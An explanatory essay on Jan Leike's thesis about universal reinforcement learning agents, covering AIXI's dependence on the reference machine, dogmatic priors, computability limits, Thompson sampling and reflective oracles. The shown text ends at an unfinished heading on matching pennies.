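# Jan Leike's thesis "Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning" and the limits of universal agents

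## Acting in an unknown world, and the case for AIXI as the ideal agent

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* is Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, completed in November 2016 at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter's supervision. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most researchers in the field look for algorithms fast enough to use, but Leike set aside limits on computing power and asked what it means for an agent to act optimally when it does not know what world it is in. The thesis draws together papers from 2014 to 2016, most of them written with Hutter. Much of it concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 and that had become the theory's standard for optimal behaviour.

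If an agent knows how its world works, choosing the best action is easy in principle. With unlimited computing power, it could play perfect chess by searching the whole tree of possible games. But no amount of computing power is enough for an agent that doesn't know its world, because it has to learn how the world works while its actions already affect its rewards. Each step it spends exploring may mean giving up rewards it already knows how to get.

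### The setting

In each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, based on the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, based on the history and the agent's latest action.

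*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the setting with a coin game. The agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head wins half the time, and guesses of zero and two each win a quarter of the time, so a good policy always guesses one. But the agent does not know whether the coins are fair, so a better policy keeps count and changes its guess if two heads turn up too often.

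The theory also needs a way to weigh near rewards against distant ones. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. The first leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 steps but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Discounting settles the comparison by giving each reward a weight that shrinks with time, most commonly by a constant factor γ per step. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected future discounted reward divided by the total weight of all future steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the first agent has a value of 0.9 at the start and the second about 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the second agent's value rises to roughly 0.94, above the first's.

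Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of future steps after which the remaining discounted reward is no more than a small, fixed fraction of the total. With γ = 0.95 and a fraction of one per cent, the effective horizon is 90 steps, and later rewards can change the value by at most 0.01. Under some other discount rules, the horizon grows over time. If a reward's weight is inversely proportional to the square of the time step, the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age. Legg and Hutter compare this to people, who seldom plan for more years than they have lived.

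This setup is standard, but the thesis drops three assumptions that most of the literature makes. The first is that the agent can see everything relevant at once. A shopper in a supermarket, for example, cannot see what is missing at home and has to remember it. The second is that the environment has only finitely many states. The third is that the agent can recover from its mistakes, as it can when a lost video game starts again. A robot that drives off a cliff may never be able to use what it learned.

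Leike still assumes that the true environment belongs to a known countable class, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. The list may be infinite, so an agent cannot always learn the world by tuning a fixed, finite set of parameters, which is why the title says "nonparametric". The most important class is that of all computable environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result. Legg and Hutter chose this class because the class of all conceivable environments is uncountable, and most of its members have too little structure for any agent to learn. Leike considers the assumption weak because current physics, including quantum mechanics and general relativity, is computable as far as anyone knows.

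Another simplification is that the agent stands outside its environment and influences it only through its actions. This is accurate for a program that plays Go, but false for a robot whose circuits are part of the world it acts on.

### How AIXI works

AIXI starts from a prior: the weights that it gives to the candidate environments before it has seen anything. To get them, Hutter fixes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program whatever. This is the reference machine, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Let K(ν) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment ν on that machine. The weight of ν is then 2^(−K(ν)), so every additional bit halves it. This is Solomonoff's prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed the underlying idea for predicting sequences. (Strictly, Hutter's class also takes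 in some environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Little in the argument here turns on this.)

The weights combine all the candidates into one, the Bayesian mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it by a formula which, with the symbols partly spelled out, reads

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions),

where w(ν) is the weight of ν and the sum runs over the whole class. The mixture ξ is a kind of environment itself, since it gives a probability for whatever may come next.

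The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each one by the probability that its environment assigned to the percepts so far and then rescales them all. In a toy example, an environment with a 2-bit program starts with a weight of 1/4 and one with a 5-bit program starts with 1/32, so the initial odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. If the agent's percepts had a probability of 0.01 under the simpler environment and 0.5 under the other, the odds become 0.08 to 0.5, and the more complex environment holds about 86 per cent of the weight the two share.

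AIXI is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the mixture over all computable environments, with shorter programs weighted more. To choose an action, it works through the tree of possible futures, picking the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the percepts that could follow, weighted by their probability in the mixture. It then takes the first step of the best plan. It has no separate rule for exploration, and tries something unfamiliar when it calculates that what it could learn is worth more than the reward it expects to lose by trying.

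### A score that AIXI cannot lose

Legg and Hutter approached the matter from the other end. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν at the start. In words, it is the policy's value averaged over all candidate environments, weighted by the prior. (The 2007 version does without discounting and instead requires that no environment ever pay out more than 1 in total. Leike uses discounted value.)

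The two toy environments show how simple environments dominate the sum. If a policy has value 0.9 in the one with the 2-bit program, that environment contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 to the score. If the same policy has value 0.2 in the one with the 5-bit program, that environment contributes 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.00625. Going from 0.2 to a perfect 1.0 in the complex environment would add 0.025, exactly as much as going from 0.9 to 1.0 in the simple one. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, therefore gets a very low score from Legg and Hutter, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

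Suppose a policy acts in an environment drawn at random, with probabilities given by the prior. Its expected reward is its value in the Bayesian mixture. Because expectations add, this is also the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the prior, which is its Legg-Hutter intelligence. AIXI is by definition the policy with the greatest value in the mixture, so no policy can score higher.

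Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence in its favour. The case for AIXI has to rest on the claims that the formula captures what people mean by intelligence and that its weights are the right ones.

### The case for AIXI

The theory behind AIXI assumes very little about the agent's world. Legg and Hutter argue that it would survive even if physics turned out not to be computable, because computable approximations to the universe would still be extremely accurate over a huge range of situations.

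The weights make Occam's razor exact. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers just as well and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for the simpler rule part of intelligence, even when it ends badly. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" earns the player the note until the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. A player too dull to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but nobody would call that the intelligent way to play. Unequal weights also answer an objection from the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all algorithms do equally well on average if every problem counts the same.

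*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a foundation, but Solomonoff's prior also has proven error bounds to support it. Suppose a program p generates an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and a predictor using this prior guesses each digit in turn. Leike gives a bound of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of p over the whole sequence, or some 139 mistakes for a 100-bit program. If the source is random, a similar bound limits how many more mistakes the predictor should expect to make than one that is given the true probabilities. Part of this success carries over to acting, since Leike proves that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one.

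All of this depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is the same for every environment. If ten bits suffice for the translation in each direction, no weight changes by more than a factor of 1,024, and the bound on mistakes rises by about 14. That increase is negligible over an infinite sequence, but the constant can be large, and then it matters over any finite stretch. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine can alter which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as both machines are simple.

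Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, called AIXI "the provably optimal universal agent". Hutter had shown that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one, and that AIXI learns to act optimally in many standard classes of problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a stronger conjecture, that AIXI's behaviour would almost surely become optimal in any computable environment. In a 2005 book that Leike quotes, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence.

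The same work identifies the main difficulty, that no program can compute either AIXI or the score. Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against a definition. The best mathematical definition of a random sequence is one that nobody can fully test for, and a definition based on a fixed list of tests would be worse, because someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. Leike argues that the ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because an ideal that no real machine could even approach would be useless. Limit computable means that some program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the agent, although no one ever knows how close the current guess is. AIXI very nearly meets this requirement, because for any margin, however small, some limit computable policy comes within that margin of AIXI's value in the mixture.

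Leike argues that AIXI, contrary to Hutter's expectation, is only a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior. He does not object to it on the grounds that it is impossible to build. The error bounds and the invariance theorem are about prediction, where the sequence continues in the same way whatever the predictor guesses, whereas an agent's choices determine what it sees.

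## Does AIXI's optimality depend on the reference machine?

Hutter's result that AIXI is Pareto optimal holds for every reference machine. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But Leike proves that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments contains all computable ones, so Pareto optimality is not a useful objective standard for comparing policies.

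The proof constructs a "buddy environment" in which a policy π outperforms a given rival. Suppose the rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must behave differently at some point, so there is a history after which π takes some action α with a higher probability than the rival does. The buddy environment replays the percepts of that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is α, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π has the higher value, which contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well everywhere. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

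By this standard, a policy that always guesses two heads in the coin game is as good as any other. Using a smaller class of environments does not easily help, because the buddy environment needs only finitely many states. AIXI still has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence, but that measure depends on the prior and therefore on the reference machine.

### The dogmatic prior

Changing the reference machine changes an environment's weight by at most a constant factor. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a factor can do serious damage. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable deterministic policy π.

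Given an ordinary prior, we can build a copy of each environment ν that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows the policy π. After the first deviation, the copy gives zero reward forever, which Leike calls "hell". If programs exist for ν and π, then one exists for the copy too, so the copy already belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers.

We then multiply all the old weights by a small number ε and divide the remaining 1 − ε among the copies in proportion to the old weights of their originals. Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε of its old weight, so the result is still a universal prior and corresponds to some universal reference machine.

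While the agent follows π, each copy assigns the percepts the same probability as its original does, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number when the agent updates its beliefs. The odds between the added copies and the originals stay at 1 − ε to ε, however long the agent follows π.

Let V be the value that the agent would expect from following π under the old prior. Under the new one,

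value of following π = ε · V + (1 − ε) · V = V,

value of deviating ≤ ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

As long as V is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. The agent therefore deviates from π only if it expects almost no future reward from following it.

Leike applies this to a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong, and let ε be 0.01. Obeying π is worth about 1/3 and deviating at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps answering wrongly two times out of three, while an agent that tossed a coin would be right half the time. AIXI can tell from its rewards which answers are wrong, but it believes with 99 per cent confidence that correcting one would make all its later rewards zero. A single non-zero reward after a deviation would rule out all the copies, but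 AIXI never deviates, so it never receives one.

The threat works only if the agent values future rewards. An agent that looks only one step ahead expects no reward for an answer it knows to be wrong, so the threat doesn't affect its choice and it learns to predict the sequence.

With ε = 0.01, the change to the machine is small, since any program for the old machine runs on the new one with 7 extra bits (−log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6). Those bits only slightly raise the bound on a pure predictor's mistakes, even over an endless sequence, but they can make an agent lose two thirds of the available reward at every stage of its lifetime.

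The same prior can keep AIXI playing one slot machine forever, as long as the machine sometimes pays out, or repeating any loop that yields some reward. Leike (2015) used the policy of doing nothing as his example in the talk *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*.

The indifference prior is a different construction for agents that ignore all rewards after some step m. The new machine reads a string of random bits at the start of each program and uses it to scramble the agent's early actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all such strings, the percepts up to step m no longer depend on the agent's actions. Every policy is then optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This result is weaker than the one for the dogmatic prior because the scrambling string has to grow with the horizon, so the result fails if the agent's horizon lengthens while the machine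 stays the same.

### What happens to the intelligence score

The policy with the lowest Legg-Hutter intelligence is a counterpart of AIXI that minimises expected reward. Its score is slightly above 0 because the class includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and AIXI's score is slightly below 1 because the class also includes one that always gives 0.

Some versions of AIXI score almost as badly as this twin. Because of discounting, a computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum by following a table of the twin's actions for a long enough initial period. With that policy as the dogma and a small enough ε, AIXI behaves in nearly the same way. It is then optimal under its own prior but scores close to the minimum under the original one.

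One can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure. Leike uses an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven") and the other to a reward of 0 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions, a policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001. Only a policy that randomises its first action can score in between.

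For an AIXI with any fixed prior, we can make whichever action it takes first the one that leads to hell. Its score then falls below 0.001, while a policy that starts with the other action scores above 0.999 even if it does nothing sensible afterwards. Every environment keeps at least a thousandth of its old weight, which is equivalent to lengthening its program by at most about ten bits.

The dogmatic prior can also give a bad policy a high intelligence score. AIXI with this prior gets the highest score on the intelligence measure that uses the same prior. If ε is small enough, the chosen policy behaves almost identically to this AIXI, so its score is nearly as high. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

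Restricting the choice to reference machines with short descriptions does not keep the ranking of agents stable, even at the top. The machine behind this dogmatic prior is hardly more complicated than the one it replaces, because "do nothing" and "one hundredth" both have very short descriptions. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference among highly intelligent agents.

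### How far AIXI is from being computable

Leike also asks whether a real program could approach AIXI. He measures this with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by how many times their statements alternate between "for all" and "there exists". Computable problems are at the bottom. Problems like whether a given program will ever halt are above them, because a program can confirm a "yes" but may run forever if the answer is "no". Limit computable problems, for which a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, come next. Anything higher requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program halts.

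No choice of reference machine makes AIXI computable. Leike proves this by reversing the dogmatic construction. If AIXI were computable, so would be an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after its first deviation. AIXI would give this environment some positive weight w. While acting in it, AIXI would learn that its own policy gets no reward, and the value it expects from that policy would fall below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

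Exact optimality is harder to compute because actions can tie. A program can produce guesses that converge to the value of each action. If two values differ, the guesses eventually settle into the right order, but if they are equal, the order may keep switching, and no finite amount of computation can confirm the tie.

A simplified version of Leike's example shows how hard this can get. It uses environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, which Hutter's full class includes. Suppose the environment draws a hidden number n, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1 and so on. Action β then leads to a reward of 1 forever. Action α does the same if there is a pair of twin primes above n, and otherwise leads to no reward. The two actions are equally good only if there are infinitely many twin primes, so an agent that prefers α in a tie has to answer that question correctly.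 Leike builds an environment that can encode every question of the form "for all i, is there a k such that…?", and no limit computable procedure can answer them all.

An agent that tolerates a small loss doesn't need to know whether two actions have exactly equal values. It can approximate each value to within half of that loss and take the action that looks best. Near-optimal versions of AIXI are therefore limit computable on any reference machine. But on one specially built machine, no policy within 1/9 of the optimum is computable, because any such policy could be used to solve the halting problem.

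*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) and the abstract of Leike's thesis both describe exact AIXI as not limit computable, but the thesis doesn't prove this. Its theorem ruling out limit computability is about the optimal agent for the special environment with the ties, not for the Bayesian mixture that AIXI uses. For AIXI, Leike proves that a limit computation with access to a halting oracle is enough, but not that it is necessary. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say more cautiously that exact AIXI "may be" that hard.

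Leike had to adjust Hutter's definition of value to get these results. In the full class, an environment may stop producing percepts. Hutter's definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, so an agent would prefer a tiny reward followed by endless zeros to a reward of 1 followed by the end of the environment. Leike counts every reward the agent receives. This properly matches expected reward and lowers the upper bounds on AIXI's difficulty by one level of the hierarchy.

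Hutter had proposed a computable approximation called AIXItl. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and collects the programs, up to length l, that are proven never to overestimate the value of their own policies. At each time step it runs each of these programs for at most t computation steps and follows the one that outputs the highest value estimate.

Under the Gödel prior, AIXItl has no verified programs to run, whatever the values of t, l and the proof length. At step k, the modified reference machine first spends k steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an impossible value of 2, and no program could pass AIXItl's test. A proof that some program passes would therefore also prove that the search never succeeds, so Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot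 prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so AIXItl can never find such a proof.

Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the modified machine always gives the same output as the old one and no environment's weight changes. AIXItl fails only because it relies on proofs, and if it switched to a stronger formal system, a new machine could be built against that system. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. He would instead run the computation that converges to near-optimal AIXI and stop it when time runs out. The result gets closer to AIXI as the time allowed increases.

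### Can a better machine or a smaller class rescue AIXI?

As Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the standard defence of Solomonoff's prior is that different versions of it converge as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that feeding the predictor existing scientific knowledge first would make the choice of machine matter little even for short sequences. This is a good answer for prediction, but it fails for AIXI because the dogmatic prior's copies and originals differ only in how they respond to actions the agent never takes.

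Another answer is that the bad machines are unnatural and nobody would choose them, but this requires a definition of "natural". Leike discusses Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to define it using a random walk over universal machines. The walk is more likely to move from one machine to another if the first can simulate the second with a short program, and the natural machines would be those it visits most often in the long run. Müller found that the walk has no stable long-run distribution, so it does not single out any machines.

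*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. It also reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a prior needed. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on one machine as a common reference point. Agreement would settle which Legg-Hutter score to report, but it would not show that the AIXI built on that machine acts well.

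Averaging over all the universal machines does not remove the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights on the machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, studies a predictor that takes a weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines. He proves that the resulting class of priors is exactly the class of ordinary Solomonoff priors.

A more practical test would require short translations in both directions between a proposed machine and a trusted one. Leike calculates upper bounds on the length of these translations for his three bad priors.

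| Prior | Extra bits needed to run old programs on the new machine | What the old machine needs a description of to run new programs |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m, the number of steps that matter | The old machine and m |
| Dogmatic | −log₂ ε, rounded up | The old machine, π and ε |
| Gödel | 0 | The old machine and Peano arithmetic |

The test would detect an indifference prior built for a long horizon. It is much less useful against the dogmatic prior, since two bits (ε = 1/4) are enough to keep an agent on a policy that it expects to be worth 1/3. Leike's own objection is that the test only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine.

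*Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids choosing a reference machine by counting as predictions only those claims that hold for every universal machine. Much of the theory of prediction meets this standard, as does the result that AIXI learns the value of its own policy. Very few claims about what that policy will be meet it.

Restricting the class of environments is more effective. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only worlds with finitely many states in which it can always get from any state to any other. If its effective horizon also grows without limit, it learns to act optimally whatever positive weights it starts with. This class excludes the dogmatic copies, because the agent can't get back out of hell. But the agent has to exclude irreversible mistakes from its beliefs in advance. An AIXI that still considers all computable environments can remain just as unwilling to deviate,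 even if every mistake in the real world is reversible.

Hutter still treats AIXI as the ideal in his later work. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) describes it as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments". This holds for restricted classes like the one above, but not for all computable environments. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "nearly parameter-free" standard, and the reference machine is one parameter that remains. Leike and Hutter had allowed that AIXI might still serve as a gold standard, even though it depends on the reference machine.

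An essay on the forum LessWrong, *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, accepts Leike's results, including his main claim that AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior, but denies that they are a defect. It argues that the choice of machine encodes knowledge, so nobody should expect it to be neutral, and that an agent behaves sensibly when it refuses to explore because it judges the risk too great. This defence is fair if the designers really have the knowledge that their machine encodes, but the dogmatic prior shows how easily a machine can give the agent a groundless fear instead.

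The essay proposes giving the agent a record of suitable interactions, so that it can learn from actions it would not have risked. This would fix the third-bit predictor if the record included a reward after a deviation. But it could not rule out every dogmatic prior, because a policy that repeats the recorded actions and then does nothing is also computable and can serve as the dogma.

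## Can an agent be sure to learn to act well, alone and among equals?

Laurent Orseau proved that whatever prior over the computable environments AIXI uses, there is an environment in which it ends up 1/2 below the best possible value and stays there. He called the cause the "good enough effect". At some point AIXI judges its current strategy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

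Leike proves this with a world that has two actions. Action β gives a reward of 1/2 every time. Action α starts a detour that gives no reward and takes up nearly the whole effective horizon. Starting a detour at step t therefore has a value of at most 1/t. Suppose AIXI gives this world a weight of 1/1,000. The world is deterministic and every percept matches it, so its weight never falls, and AIXI always expects at least 0.0005 from staying with β. If AIXI kept taking detours forever, its estimate of their value would converge to the true value, which is below 0.0005 after step 2,000. So AIXI must eventually stop taking detours.

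Another world could behave in the same way until AIXI has stopped choosing α for good, and then change so that α gives a reward of 1 every time. AIXI would never find out, and would keep receiving 1/2 per step when it could receive 1.

To avoid this, an agent must keep exploring forever, for an entire effective horizon each time. A worthwhile reward may take that long to reach, and it may have appeared since the agent last explored.

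### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

A policy is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class. This standard does not depend on a prior. It has several versions, which differ in the mistakes they allow.

- **Strong:** with probability one, the gap to the best value shrinks to zero. For any margin, there is a step after which the gap never exceeds it again.
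- **In mean:** the expected gap shrinks to zero. The agent may go on making big mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less likely.
- **Weak:** with probability one, the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. The agent may go on making big mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that pulls the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean, because it is certain to make a mistake at every power of 2, however late. If it instead pulls the bad machine at each step t with an independent probability of 1/t, it is optimal in mean. But it will make infinitely many mistakes, so it isn't strongly optimal.

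Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal across all computable environments. Lattimore's agent BayesExp is weakly optimal. It behaves like AIXI, but starts a phase of pure exploration whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. This works only if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise, exploration would take up a fixed share of its life.

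### How Thompson sampling works

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, whatever the discount rule. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for problems like the choice between slot machines. Leike's version for general environments uses a series of small positive numbers ε that fall towards zero:

1. Repeat the next two steps forever.
2. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
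3. Follow a policy that is optimal in that environment for one effective horizon, with ε as the fraction of the discounted reward that may be left after it.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent commits for 90 steps when ε is 0.01 and for 135 steps when ε is 0.001. This lets it carry out plans that take many steps. Suppose it gives a total weight of 10 per cent to worlds with a reward at the end of a 90-step corridor. If it drew again at every step, it might have to draw such a world 90 times in a row to reach the end. Because it commits for at least 90 steps, it has to draw one only once.

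Random draws also protect the agent from a dogmatic prior. Even if 99 per cent of the weight is on the threatening worlds, the agent still draws a world without the threat about one time in a hundred, and it can then find out that deviating earns more reward.

### Why it converges in mean but not almost surely

To see why the method works, Leike sorts the environments the agent might draw into three groups:

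- **Good environments** have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment. The true environment is one of them.
- **Overestimates** promise more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one, its rewards are disappointing, and the environment loses weight.
- **Underestimates** promise less than the true environment can give. Acting on one may teach the agent nothing, because the true environment may behave exactly as predicted along that path. But when the agent draws a good environment instead, it earns more than the underestimates allow, and they lose weight.

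The weight of the true environment does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing good environments, and the other two groups gradually lose their weight.

This argument is easy to make exact if the environments are deterministic. If they involve chance, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so Leike's full proof takes another route. He shows that the environments that keep a substantial weight come to agree about what will happen under the agent's own behaviour. That behaviour includes, with some minimum probability, the optimal policy of each of these environments, so they must also nearly agree about those policies. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one drawn, and suppose they agree to within δ on the value of each other's optimal policies. Then

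best value in μ ≤ value of μ's best policy in ρ + δ ≤ best value in ρ + δ ≤ value of ρ's best policy in μ + 2δ.

The policy that the agent follows is therefore within 2δ of the best.

The convergence is not almost sure, because the agent has to keep checking for changes. In Leike's example, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step, and a short path leads nowhere. The agent also considers worlds in which the path opens up at step 10, at step 1,000 or at any other step. Each check rules out the worlds in which the path should have opened by then, but infinitely many remain, so the agent never stops checking, though it checks less and less often. After the first step down the path, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to going on. With a discount factor of 0.95, it loses at least 0.024 in value each time.

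Leike expected that drawing again at every step, though very inefficient, could give strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter found another way to achieve it in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Their "inquisitive" agent explores with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. If its horizon is bounded, its value converges to the best value with probability one in every computable environment.

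### What the guarantee costs

A Bayesian can object that Thompson sampling explores even when it isn't worth it. Suppose a safe slot machine always pays 0.999. One of 100 other machines always pays 1, the rest pay nothing, and each of the 100 is equally likely to be the good one. Over 100 steps, a Bayesian agent with a moderate horizon plays the safe machine and earns 0.1 less than an agent that knows the best machine. A Thompson sampler that draws a new hypothesis after every pull tries about 50 machines before it finds the right one, so it loses about 50. If it kept to each hypothesis for 90 steps, as in Leike's version, it would lose about 99.

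The sampler that draws after every pull eventually earns 0.001 more per step than the Bayesian, but it needs about 50,000 steps to make up for the reward it lost while searching. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on what happens in any finite period, so this delay doesn't count against the sampler. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid mistakes that it cannot undo.

Small experiments show the same weakness. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested several of these agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where they had to find a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. An approximation of the Bayesian agent soon began to collect rewards, but in 50 runs Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides attributes this to Thompson sampling's tendency to stick with poor policies for too long. It still did better than the standard Q-learning algorithm with purely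 random exploration. The Bayesian agent's lead does not count against Orseau's result, because these mazes are far simpler than the worlds in which AIXI stops exploring too soon.

### The grain of truth problem

If the environment contains other learning agents, each has to predict the others while they try to predict it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a game forever come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each of them gives a positive prior probability to what the others actually do. This positive probability is called the "grain of truth". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and in an approximate one, no player can gain more than a small margin by doing so.

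AIXI has no grain of truth about another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and a world that contains AIXI isn't one of them. Simply adding such worlds to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the Bayesian agent for the larger class is usually even more complex and falls outside that class too.

Before 2016, researchers knew only small classes that avoid this. One is for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Leike's version, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. The class contains all policies that cooperate until some set step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player's best reply is always in this class, whatever its prior over these policies. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the other player's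 last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a class that contains every computable policy as well as its own Bayesian agents. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Taylor and Fallenstein had developed from ideas of Paul Christiano's. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. (If a program sometimes runs forever without giving an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output.)

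The oracle avoids the liar paradox because it can randomise. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. A definite yes makes the program output 0, and a definite no makes it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to randomise in that case.

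Earlier work had proved that such oracles exist without showing how to find one. Leike and colleagues give a search that gradually approaches such an oracle. It numbers all possible questions and builds a tree of partial oracles. At level 3, for instance, a partial oracle answers the first three questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/8. The search runs the programs in those questions for three steps and checks whether the answers contradict the results. If they don't, it moves on to level 4, with one more question and finer probabilities. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it goes back and tries another branch.

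Because a full reflective oracle exists, at least one branch goes on forever. Each level has finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and the search's answers eventually stop changing. The oracle is therefore limit computable, although it is not computable.

The new class consists of all environments that a program can simulate with the help of this oracle. A program with the oracle can also calculate the Bayesian mixture over the class, so the mixture is itself a member. What remains is to show that such a program can act optimally. Ties between actions defeat ordinary programs, but the oracle gets round them. Let V(α) and V(β) be the values of the two actions, and write a program that outputs 1 with probability

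(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2.

The agent then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and chooses α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent chooses α. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, but both actions are optimal, so the agent doesn't have to detect ties. The class therefore contains its own Bayesian agents, and each has a grain of truth about the others.

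### Learning to play matching pennies

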